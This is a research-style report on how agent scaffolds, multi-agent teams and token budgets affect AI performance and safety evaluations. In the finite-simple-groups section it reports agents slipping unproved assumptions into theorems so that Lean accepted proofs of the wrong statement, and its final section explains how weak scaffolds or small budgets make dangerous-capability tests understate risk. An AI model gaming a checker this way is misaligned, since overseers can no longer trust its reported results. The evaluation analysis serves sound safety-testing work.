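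The gap between the best scaffolds and the simple loop was widest in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model in the simple loop did not match the previous generation's best agent. The latest results suggest the gap may be narrowing, but AISI cannot tell whether scaffolds are losing their value. The benchmark may have become too easy to show a difference, or developers may not yet have built good scaffolds for the newest models. The comparison also favours scaffolds, because it compares the best of many designs with one fixed loop, and a design can score higher by using more tokens.

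### The gap in 2026

By September 2026, the main version of the benchmark had become too easy. Vals AI's leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent, which SWE-bench uses to compare models with "no special scaffold structure". DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4% for 10 cents per task. A better scaffold could add at most 3 points to Opus 5's score, so the gap between scaffolds on this benchmark had to close, whether or not scaffolds still help with harder work.

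More recently, Ramp, a business software company, tested models on harder programming tasks, both in their developers' own scaffolds and in a generic one with only a shell. In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, the blogger micjm (2026) compared the results for 13 models with an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The table shows the three models that lost the most performance in the generic scaffold and the three that lost the least.

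| Model | Ability index | Developer's scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |

Across all 13 models, the more capable ones tended to lose less (p = 0.051). A ceiling effect can't explain this, since even the best model failed more than a quarter of the tasks. But ability accounted for only about 30% of the variation. Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have almost the same index, yet one lost 0.8 points and the other 9.8. Two of the three models that lost the most are from OpenAI, so part of the pattern may reflect how closely a developer trains its models on its own scaffold. The chart also compares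 stronger and weaker models that were all available in late 2026, rather than successive generations of one model line.

Additional agents still seem to help the strongest models a little. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), a chart of developers' own figures, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8 on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and at 91.9 in a mode with sub-agents. The 3.1-point difference amounts to about three tasks out of 89 and is smaller than the 3.8-point gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.8.

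Some results go against the trend. Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between scaffolds in Starace's experiment, and GPT-5.2 gained far more than GPT-5-mini from Lumelsky's recursive scaffold. In both cases the better scaffold had different tools or a different way of handling long texts, which a more capable model may have been better able to use.

### Training a model on its scaffold's transcripts

The same-size training baseline is a more controlled test of whether a model can absorb a scaffold. In their distillation experiments, Gai and colleagues trained a student model on transcripts of a scaffolded teacher's runs, then had it do the whole task alone. The student was usually the same model as the one in the scaffold.

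Their smallest experiments used transformers with about 680,000 parameters. In one, ordinary code solved small Sokoban puzzles with A* search, a standard route-finding algorithm, and the model only chose the two most promising moves from each position. This system solved 99% of puzzles like those in training and 98% of a set with mostly longer solutions. Student models that had to write out the search themselves had accuracy close to the original model's. More transcripts, longer training and different mixtures of data did not close the gap. Larger students came within 13 percentage points of the teacher but never matched it. With another search method, the largest students outperformed their teacher.

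The most realistic experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight model with 1.7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. The scaffold arranged calls to the model in a tree. In the largest version, 64 calls each wrote a solution independently, and 16 more each combined four of those solutions into a new one. Four calls then combined the results, and a last call wrote the final answer.

This system of 85 calls reached 43.6%, while the model alone scored about 31%. Students of the same size levelled off near 36%, so the best recovered about two fifths of the gain. Students trained on small trees recovered most of their teachers' gains, but those trained on three-level trees did much worse. Adjusting more of the model's parameters during training added only about 2 points. When Gai and colleagues used a student with 4 billion parameters instead, it scored higher than the teacher.

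They interpret the gap as a limit on what a model of that size can represent, in line with their theorem about reachability. The experiments leave room for other explanations:

- Copying a whole transcript is a hard way to learn. Training that rewards correct answers, however the model reaches them, might bring a student of the same size closer.
- The 4-billion-parameter model is presumably better at mathematics to begin with, so it may not have needed to learn the tree's procedure.
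- A majority vote over 85 independent answers might match the tree, in which case the student failed to absorb extra computation rather than a clever structure.
- Qwen3-1.7B ran with its extended reasoning turned off.

In another experiment, the same researchers had a small model evaluate arithmetic expressions with 20 operations, and they varied how many of the 20 steps it learned to write out. A model that wrote only a few steps did far worse alone than in a scaffold, where software checked each proposed step against the correct one. A model that wrote out 19 or 20 steps matched the scaffolded version without any checking.

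These results are consistent with the convergence that AISI observed, because a new model may be larger than its predecessor, it usually writes longer reasoning, and its developer has probably trained it on agent work. In the experiments, a larger student or a longer chain of reasoning could close the gap. Training on agent work can move a skill such as planning into the weights, as *DCAS* found. A scaffold can therefore provide a gain that training doesn't transfer to a model of the same size, and still become unnecessary when the next model comes out.

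A larger scaffold may then restore the advantage. Gai and colleagues also tested QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model already trained specifically to write olympiad proofs. Trees of five to seven calls did not clearly improve its results on 300 problems, but a tree of 40 calls did. A full transcript of the larger tree is about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times the context window available for training. The student could not have learned to reproduce such a run in one response, even if its weights had enough capacity.

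### Parts that developers removed

Developers also get evidence by removing parts of their scaffolds when a new model arrives. In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of doing this with a scaffold that built web applications from a short request. A planner expanded the request into a specification, a generator wrote the code in "sprints" of one feature each, and an evaluator clicked through the running program to look for faults.

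The engineer asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a program for making retro video games. A single agent produced a program in which the game did not respond to the controls. The full scaffold produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. This is a large improvement in one example, but the single agent might have found the fault itself with a fraction of the additional budget.

Later changes show which parts the newer models could do without.

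| Part of the scaffold | What happened to it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts with a fresh context | Removed with Opus 4.5 | The model no longer rushed to finish as its context filled up |
| Sprints | Removed with Opus 4.6 | The model could work coherently for over two hours |
| Evaluator after every sprint | Reduced to checks after a complete build | Many tasks no longer needed it |
| Planner | Kept | Without it, the generator built fewer features |

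The engineer first tried to simplify everything at once, could not match the original results, and then removed one part at a time. The evaluator remained useful on harder requests. When the scaffold built a music-production program with Opus 4.6, for $124 in tokens, the evaluator found two features that the generator had left unfinished. Users could not drag clips along the timeline, and the record button captured no sound. These decisions rest on one person's judgement of a few runs, though the engineer did look at what each part contributed.

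*Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (leehanchung, 2026) predicts that almost all of the code around the model will "dissolve into the next generation of models". The code it lists includes rules about which tools an agent may use. A more capable model might make a planner redundant, but not these rules, because they limit what the model is allowed to do.

Scaffolding built for an older model can also hold a new one back. tianpan.co's *The Scaffolding Audit* (2026) gives the example of an orchestrator that splits every job into five because an older model could not manage longer ones. The new model then never receives a whole job. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every seven months, as the post assumes from METR's estimate, a job that once needed five parts would fit into one after about 16 months. A team that changes only the model may then see a small improvement and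 blame the model.

Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, dates this problem to the end of 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. It says that models were by then ahead of their scaffolds, and that Claude Code took advantage of this in February 2025 by giving the model a shell and control of the loop. AISI measured the largest advantage for scaffolds at about the same time, so any surplus ability in the models had not yet shown up in the scores from AISI's simple loop.

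Better models can also make larger scaffolds practical. Anthropic at first ran each agent in a single isolated computing environment, because earlier models could not reason well about several at once. With later models, the single environment became the limitation, so the company redesigned the system to let one agent direct work in many. The engineer who removed the sprints expects that as models improve, there will be just as many useful designs, but for harder tasks.

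### Scaffolds written by models

If a model can write a good scaffold for itself, people no longer need to supply one. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a bare loop with a shell and let each revise it for up to 20 rounds. The finished scaffolds all ran the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 448 tasks that the nine models had not seen while writing them.

| Scaffold | Web search and hard questions | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
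|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting loop | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Written by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Made by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

About four fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's overall gain came from the search tasks. The starting loop had no search tool, so GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tools to search the web and clean up the pages it fetched. Building them took real engineering, but they mostly filled an obvious gap in the loop. Huang and colleagues note that the planner and verifier in the finished scaffold did very little. On general tasks, the finished scaffold beat the human-made one by two tasks out of 64 in a single run.

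The selection of tasks probably made the gains larger. Huang and colleagues ran 12 scaffolds on 2,329 candidate tasks and kept those on which better scaffolds tended to score higher. Four models wrote the 12 scaffolds, and three of those models later took the top three places in the ranking. The benchmark may therefore favour the kinds of scaffold these models write.

Searching for a better scaffold also involves many attempts at the practice tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared this search with other ways of using the same five attempts per task. The table shows averages for three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In the right-hand column, a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed its tests, and the methods that revise something could use the test results.

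| Method | Accuracy without tests | Solved at least once, with tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt in the original scaffold | 68.2% | – |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One scaffold for all tasks, revised each round | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A separate scaffold for each task, revised each round | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Wang and colleagues found that revising a shared scaffold solved fewer tasks than making independent attempts with the original one. When test results guided the revisions, a single attempt with the final scaffold scored 69.7%, only 2.1 points above the original, even though the scaffold had been revised using the same tasks. The improvements also carried over poorly to other tasks.

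The result on games was much better. On the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, revising the scaffold separately for each game scored 80% higher than repeatedly revising the play itself at the same budget. On a second set of games, it scored 11% higher. Games have unfamiliar rules and give feedback after every level, so there is more to learn between attempts. However, a scaffold revised during a game can store what the system has learned about that game, which does not make it a better scaffold for other games.

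### ARC-AGI-3 and unseen games

ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in a series of small grid worlds without explaining the controls or the goal. The score, from 0 to 100, is based on completed levels, with a deduction if the agent used more actions than people did. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) used it in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* to test whether models can write scaffolds that work on unseen games.

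Each model wrote a complete scaffold for itself, tried it on five games, and revised it twice using records of those games. No person edited the code or gave advice. The study followed 27 such series from nine combinations of model and reasoning setting. It ran all three versions in each series on 25 games, including 20 that the models had not used for revisions, for a total of 2,025 evaluations.

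The first versions averaged about 25 points on both the five practice games and the unseen ones. After two revisions, scores rose by 8.42 points on the practice games but only 2.80 on the unseen games, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35. The result is compatible with no benefit or a moderate one, since a study of this size would reliably detect only changes of about 6.5 points or more. Fifteen series improved on unseen games and 12 got worse. In one series with GPT-5.6 Sol, the revisions cut the cost per game from $31 to $7 and the score from 44 to 22.

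The models might have done better if they had sometimes left the code unchanged. They could keep an earlier version, but all 54 revisions changed at least 84 lines. When Lehmann and Vahdati selected the version that scored highest on the practice games, the gain on unseen games rose to 4.53 points (0.81 to 8.68) and only five series got worse. They devised this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

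There is less evidence about transfer to new models. In Evo-Bench, the gains also appeared with two other models running the scaffolds, but Huang and colleagues repeated the whole search for each one, so the results show that the method works with several models but don't test whether a finished scaffold does. The gains were 5 to 10 points for the strongest of the three models and 14 to 15 for the weakest. Lehmann and Vahdati swapped finished scaffolds between models. Scaffolds written by GPT-5.6 Sol did not help Terra and Luna, weaker models in the same family, and Sol scored close to zero in scaffolds written by a Claude Sonnet model.

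People have done much better than the models at designing scaffolds for these games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 on the public games in a simple loop that kept its earlier reasoning and compacted its history. It scored 100 in Tycho, a scaffold that Lehmann and others developed with human guidance. Tycho's developers used all the public games when choosing its design, so part of that difference may not carry over to other games.

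Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, examined why a designed procedure helps when it gives the model no new facts. Adding one sentence that encouraged the agent to stop and report difficulties, and a script that then told it to continue, raised ARC-AGI-3 scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points. This also helped in most comparisons on a set of mazes, but not clearly on Terminal-Bench, and it used more tokens. A scaffold designed for ARC-AGI-3 still did better, even with GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent already knew the convention for restarting a game after losing but did not use it reliably, and having ordinary code handle restarts recovered 34–60% of the specialised scaffold's lead.

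The next generation of models needed much less of this help. According to Lehmann and Vahdati, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 on the official leaderboard in a simple scaffold that preserves its reasoning, while the scaffolds it wrote for itself scored between 92.6 and 97.6. Human design had added about 60 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on this benchmark but could add almost nothing to GPT-6 Astra's. Some models may have been trained on the public games, which would make the change look larger than it is. And because Astra scored 99.9, the benchmark can't show whether a scaffold would help it on harder tasks.

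## Case reports: long projects run by teams of agents

Most of the experiments so far use tasks that an agent can finish in minutes or hours. A few developers have instead run teams of agents on one project for days or weeks. Nobody has shown a single run completing any of the projects in this table, though nobody seems to have published a serious attempt either.

| Project | Agents | Time | What checked the work | What people contributed |
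|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, August 2026 | Dozens | 11 days | Lean | Occasional priorities from one researcher |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, repeat run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | Lean | A list of milestones and 47 proved lemmas |
| Classification of finite simple groups, October 2026 | Dozens | 24 days | Lean | A plan, and direction throughout |
| C compiler, early 2026 | 16 | Two weeks | Test suites and an existing compiler | The tests, designed by one researcher |

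Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Formalisation, which means translating a human proof into such a language, is slow because the translator must write out the steps that human proofs skip because they seem obvious.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. If the exponent n is a whole number above 2, the equation has no solution in which a, b and c are all positive whole numbers. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, and Claude agents formalised a simplified version of it. According to Anthropic, several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform from the Columbia University group DAPLab. The platform's central idea is a single tree of statements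 linked by Lean proofs (DAPLab, 2026).

Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and other agents could query the platform for unproved statements that were ready to work on. Each proof had its own file, which Lean compiled using the statements the proof relied on, without needing their proofs. Many agents could therefore work at once without editing the same files, and none had to keep track of the whole project.

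Lean can reject a bad proof, but it can't detect that the statement an agent is trying to prove is false. Agents therefore reviewed one another's statements before any agent started on a proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the last day, a reviewer passed a false lemma. Another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about.

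The run used about six billion output tokens and produced 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,511 theorems in the final proof. The platform had checked each proof separately, so Anthropic then compiled everything as one project and ran two independent checking tools, one of which confirmed that the final statement was the intended one. People wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line goal, but the agents built on Mathlib, Lean's main library, and adapted 106 files from two earlier formalisation projects.

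The failed attempts are some evidence that the shared tree mattered, but the comparison is not controlled, because the successful run could reuse their work, which supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate. The comparison is also between two ways of organising a team, so it doesn't show what one agent could do with the same tree.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later run without Prove2Me. One lead agent and 999 helpers repeated the proof with a shell, a file editor, a shared code repository and an ordinary database. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long. No researcher steered them, though the scaffold sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining.

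This fits the earlier evidence that newer models need less specialised scaffolding. But the second team also had a better model and a large head start. It received 59 intermediate milestones, the definitions they used, and 47 lemmas from the first proof, so much of the planning was already done. The effects of this help, the new model and the larger team can't be separated in this run.

### The classification of finite simple groups

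Finite groups describe symmetries, and all of them are built from finite simple groups. The proof that mathematicians have found every finite simple group takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete Lean version of about 43.1 million lines.

The company's staff first drew up a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese account of the project. Agents claimed tasks from a shared list. Some split up theorems or searched for existing results, while others wrote proofs, reviewed statements or merged code.

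Early on, agents often proved something slightly different from what the project needed. Asked to prove a theorem, an agent would add an assumption that nobody had proved. Lean accepted the proof because the conclusion followed from the assumption. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on such assumptions.

The project almost stalled on 13 October, nearly two weeks into the run. Dozens of agents wrote code all day but finished only one of the planned tasks. The remaining theorems contained many unsolved parts, and the agents could not tell how much progress their proofs made. Axiom's staff then divided the work into smaller tasks and required agents to explain how the pieces would combine into the original result.

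Some of the difficulty came from the published mathematics, which differed in 34 noteworthy places from what the formal proof needed. The most serious involved a 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. An agent found a counterexample to one step of the argument, though the theorem itself still held. Axiom consulted two specialists, and the agents then proved a new result that allowed another route. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route that did not need the new result.

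Humans contributed more than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors, and about 1.2 million lines came from an existing formalisation of part of the proof. Axiom used a changing mixture of models that it has not named, so outsiders cannot run a baseline with the same models.

### A C compiler without an orchestrator

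In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a much simpler team. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the same code for a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can execute. They had no orchestrator and could not send each other messages. Each agent ran in an endless loop in which it chose a task, wrote a small file to claim it, did the work, merged its changes with the others' and started again with a fresh context.

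The team wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. At first, each agent could pick a different failing test. This stopped working when the agents began to compile Linux, because all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes.

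The solution was a new test that used GCC, an established compiler, to locate errors. It compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel failed, the fault was probably in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and compiling some of those with GCC narrowed it down further. Each agent could now look for a different bug. Extra agents had been useless until a person devised this way of checking their work.

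The compiler still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and new features often broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to fix several of its limitations but did not fully succeed. Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, so the underlying model's ability mattered too.

### Two systems with published baselines

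None of these projects includes a test of the same model with the same budget and a simpler scaffold. Two older systems come closer to such a comparison, though their tasks were much smaller.

Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built a pipeline for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. One model call wrote a solution and another improved it. The same model then checked the solution and listed its errors, and further calls corrected them. The pipeline accepted a solution only after it had passed several checks in a row. The pipeline is now mainly of historical interest, but it is a rare case in which the same models also have published scores without the scaffold.

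With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems. In the baseline, where each model made 32 attempts and chose the best one, Gemini earned 31.6% of the available points, Grok 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. Making several attempts therefore does not fully explain the pipeline's gain. But the two methods used different numbers of tokens, and some of the improvement may come from the more careful instructions to the verifier.

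Unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the same six problems in July 2025 without this pipeline. Google's model explored several solutions in parallel, so its result does not show what one chain of reasoning could do. Later models' scores on these problems are hard to interpret because the solutions are now public. At the 2026 olympiad, the Nemotron system described earlier still used many attempts and model judges to reach a gold-medal score.

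Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches for better programs. It stores programs with their scores and prompts Gemini models to propose changes, showing them some of the successful programs. An automatic evaluator then runs and scores each new version. One algorithm it discovered multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice.

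The developers also ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time. They used two kinds of problem, matrix multiplication and arranging as many spheres as possible around a central one. Results got worse when they left background information out of the prompts, used only a small model, or removed the evolutionary search, so that the models kept revising the same starting program instead of building on earlier successes.

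That last version is close to an equal-compute baseline, because it amounts to repeated sampling with the same evaluator and the developers compared the versions as computation increased. The comparison is good evidence that building on earlier results helped with these problems. However, the baseline could not use the results of its own earlier attempts. A plain-loop agent that read the scores and kept notes would be a stronger baseline, but the ablations did not include one.

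### What a success report can establish

A report of a finished project shows that the whole system, including the people, tools and earlier work it used, can produce the result. It doesn't show how often the system would succeed or which parts were necessary.

Running the missing single-agent baseline would be slow. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, a single agent would need almost two years to write the six billion tokens of the first Fermat run. If Carlini's 16 agents worked for the full two weeks, one agent at the same pace would have taken 32 weeks. The single agent might have cost about as much as the team, so the team's advantage could be mostly speed.

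韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that in a Tsinghua University project on the same classification of groups, running independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times faster than running them one at a time. The agents formalised four major theorems in about seven months. The proof contained chains of up to 458 dependent results, and adding agents cannot remove the need to settle how each result supports the next.

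The experiment would be affordable on a smaller project. Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. Someone could give a single agent the same tree, tools and token budget on a theorem of that size, and repeat both versions several times.

Repetition matters because published projects are not a random sample. Suppose 20 teams each try a project with a 10% chance of success. There is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, and readers may hear only about that one. The reports disclose some failures. Anthropic describes the abandoned attempts at Fermat's theorem, and Martin notes that more than half of the 100-agent runs on a single shared machine had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of resources. But these projects eventually worked, and a developer whose project never worked has much less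 reason to write about it.

The human contribution can also be hard to reconstruct afterwards, because a finished proof doesn't show what people did to help produce it. When an AI system completed a formalisation about sphere packing in February 2026, a Lean user asked on the community's chat whether people had requested the software upgrade, helped correct a proof tool or adjusted the plan (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026).

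### Why most successes have a reliable checker

In a long project, agents have to build on work they did not do. Even a tiny error rate would compound over the 29,511 theorems in the Fermat proof, but Lean stops errors from accumulating. An agent can use another's theorem without reading its proof, and a failed attempt uses tokens but does not damage the rest of the project.

A checker also makes a success easier to publicise. Anyone with enough computing power can recompile a Lean proof, whereas a team's long analysis of a company or a historical question might take experts months to assess. Case reports may therefore be concentrated in mathematics and programming partly because successes there are easier to recognise.

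These projects also had goals already known to be achievable. Mathematicians had proved both theorems, and GCC could compile Linux long before Claude's compiler existed. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalise the same theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result. Work is harder to divide when the steps to a solution aren't known. AlphaEvolve shows that a checker can also support new discoveries, but each of its candidates is a program that the evaluator can score immediately.

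Even a perfect proof checker misses important faults, such as Axiom's hidden assumptions. It also gives agents no reason to produce qualities that it doesn't measure. About two in five theorem statements in the Fermat proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. After Lean and Mathlib were upgraded, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. Similarly, Claude's compiler passed nearly all its tests, but the programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produced with every optimisation turned off. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that rushing large-scale formalisation could do lasting damage to the field.

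Some teams of agents have done well without an automatic checker. Huang and Yang's pipeline and the Nemotron system both relied on models to judge written proofs, although one wrong proof got past Nemotron's judges. Anthropic's research agents improved results on an internal test of open-ended web research, where no program can prove an answer complete. These tasks were all much shorter than the projects above, so an undetected mistake had less time to spread.

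A larger possible counterexample is OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents for 88 hours on one of the hardest problems in mathematics. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reported that outside mathematicians would review the paper, so the final check included human judgement. The agents may also have used a proof checker during the work. A clearer counterexample would be a project that lasted for weeks, relied only on model judges to catch errors, and produced a result that experts later found correct.

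## Safety evaluations: how scaffolds and budgets change the measured risk

Developers and governments test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a weapon. The results influence whether a company releases a model and which safeguards it adds. A weak scaffold or a small token budget can lower a model's scores, so that ordinary benchmarks understate its usefulness and safety tests understate its risk.

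### What a safety test has to estimate

Someone planning a cyberattack can rerun a model many times, write tools for it and spend weeks improving the setup. A safety test therefore has to estimate what a determined user could get from the model, which may be far more than testers get at first. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines the target as the score the model would probably reach with as much fine-tuning, prompting and inference compute as "a motivated bad actor" would use.

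Testers can underestimate an agent's capabilities for mundane reasons, such as a missing tool or a grader that rejects correct answers. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives several examples from ordinary benchmarks. Better scaffolds raised leading models' performance on SWE-bench by up to 20%. A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks, and overly strict grading on CORE-Bench understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%. Similar faults in a safety test would cause it to understate the risk.

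Testers cannot easily tell when they have done enough, because another technique can nearly always raise the score. They could put in more effort than any likely attacker would, but Google DeepMind thinks this is probably too conservative and calls the right amount of effort an open question. That amount also depends on the attacker, since a state agency has far more resources than a lone criminal.

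Tests can also overestimate risk. METR has found that agents generally do better on programming benchmarks than in messier real settings, so it treats benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real-world capability. A test with a small budget can therefore underestimate a model's skill at the test tasks and still overestimate the harm the model could do.

### Larger budgets in a simple scaffold

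Most agent tests stop a run after a fixed budget of tokens or steps. Until late 2025, a larger budget rarely changed the results, because models tended to get stuck early. But in March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, based on work with the testing company Irregular.

AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of its tasks with this budget but not with 10 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have led evaluators to conclude that the models couldn't do these tasks. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount.

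The 50 million tokens include the history that the loop resends with every call, so if a call reads 100,000 tokens on average, they are enough for only about 500 calls. The average run at this limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Safety testers may find this expensive because they have to repeat many tasks several times with every model, whereas an attacker with one target may need only one success.

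Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $10 and 30% of runs succeed, each success costs about $33. This figure is high when the budget is too small for any run to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already failed. Cost per success gives a better idea of which attackers could afford the method than a success rate does.

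A later summary, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, describes a simulated 32-step cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI also estimated time horizons, but at an 80% chance of success instead of the 50% in METR's scaffold comparison. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

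Small budgets have this effect because long tasks need more tokens. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each of 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 programming tasks from METR. The tokens used in these runs grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, with a lot of variation. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which affects a measure based on task length more than it would affect an average score.

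The budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. For models released over the previous year, time horizons grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so each doubling took about five eighths as long. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so tests at the smaller budget underestimated their ability more than that of older models.

AISI says it "cannot precisely quantify the relative contributions of scaffold design and model capability" to the gain. It thinks the ability to use a long run depends on the model, because newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of scaffold. But the scaffold was also necessary, because a run of this length overflows the context window many times and AISI relied on compaction to keep it going.

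If a team of agents completes a long attack with 50 million tokens, testers should give a plain loop the same budget before attributing the success to the use of a team. A loop that failed with 2.5 million tokens might succeed with 50 million.

### Where extra tokens help

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical study behind much of AISI's summary, covers several other fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks, all in a ReAct-style scaffold. They raised the token limits, added compaction and let the model submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was right. The table shows how much the models gained from larger budgets than published tests usually allow.

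| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

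Larger token budgets also help in programming. AISI's summary reports a rise of about 25% on the two programming benchmarks when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The gains there were small because the usual limits on these benchmarks are already high enough to capture most of that rise. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems.

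On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual small budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where submitting more answers raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the model learned whether each one was right and by 9.3 points when it did not.

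Larger budgets may raise measured risk more in cybersecurity than in biology, though neither AISI paper tests this directly. An attacker who has broken into a system usually knows it, so the feedback in AISI's cybersecurity tests is fairly realistic. In biology, a failed experiment can take weeks and may not reveal which step went wrong.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, even when the model had no way to know which one was correct. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. As with other forms of repeated sampling, a user who cannot check the answers would have a lower success rate than the headline scores.

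The study also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. On the three benchmarks where agents work with tools over many steps, the single run did better until the total was close to the study's limit, even though the scoring favored the ten runs by counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, the ten runs moved ahead only at 23 to 30 million tokens. At least on tasks like these, a long run therefore has benefits that many short runs with the same total budget do not provide. The benefit of splitting the budget was also generally smaller for newer models.

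Other results show less benefit from large budgets. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per task, its highest limit at the time, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. The tasks were mostly programming, so this result fits the table. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that performance plateaued in longer runs across ten leading models. That study left out methods that compress the context, which may partly explain why its results differ from AISI's.

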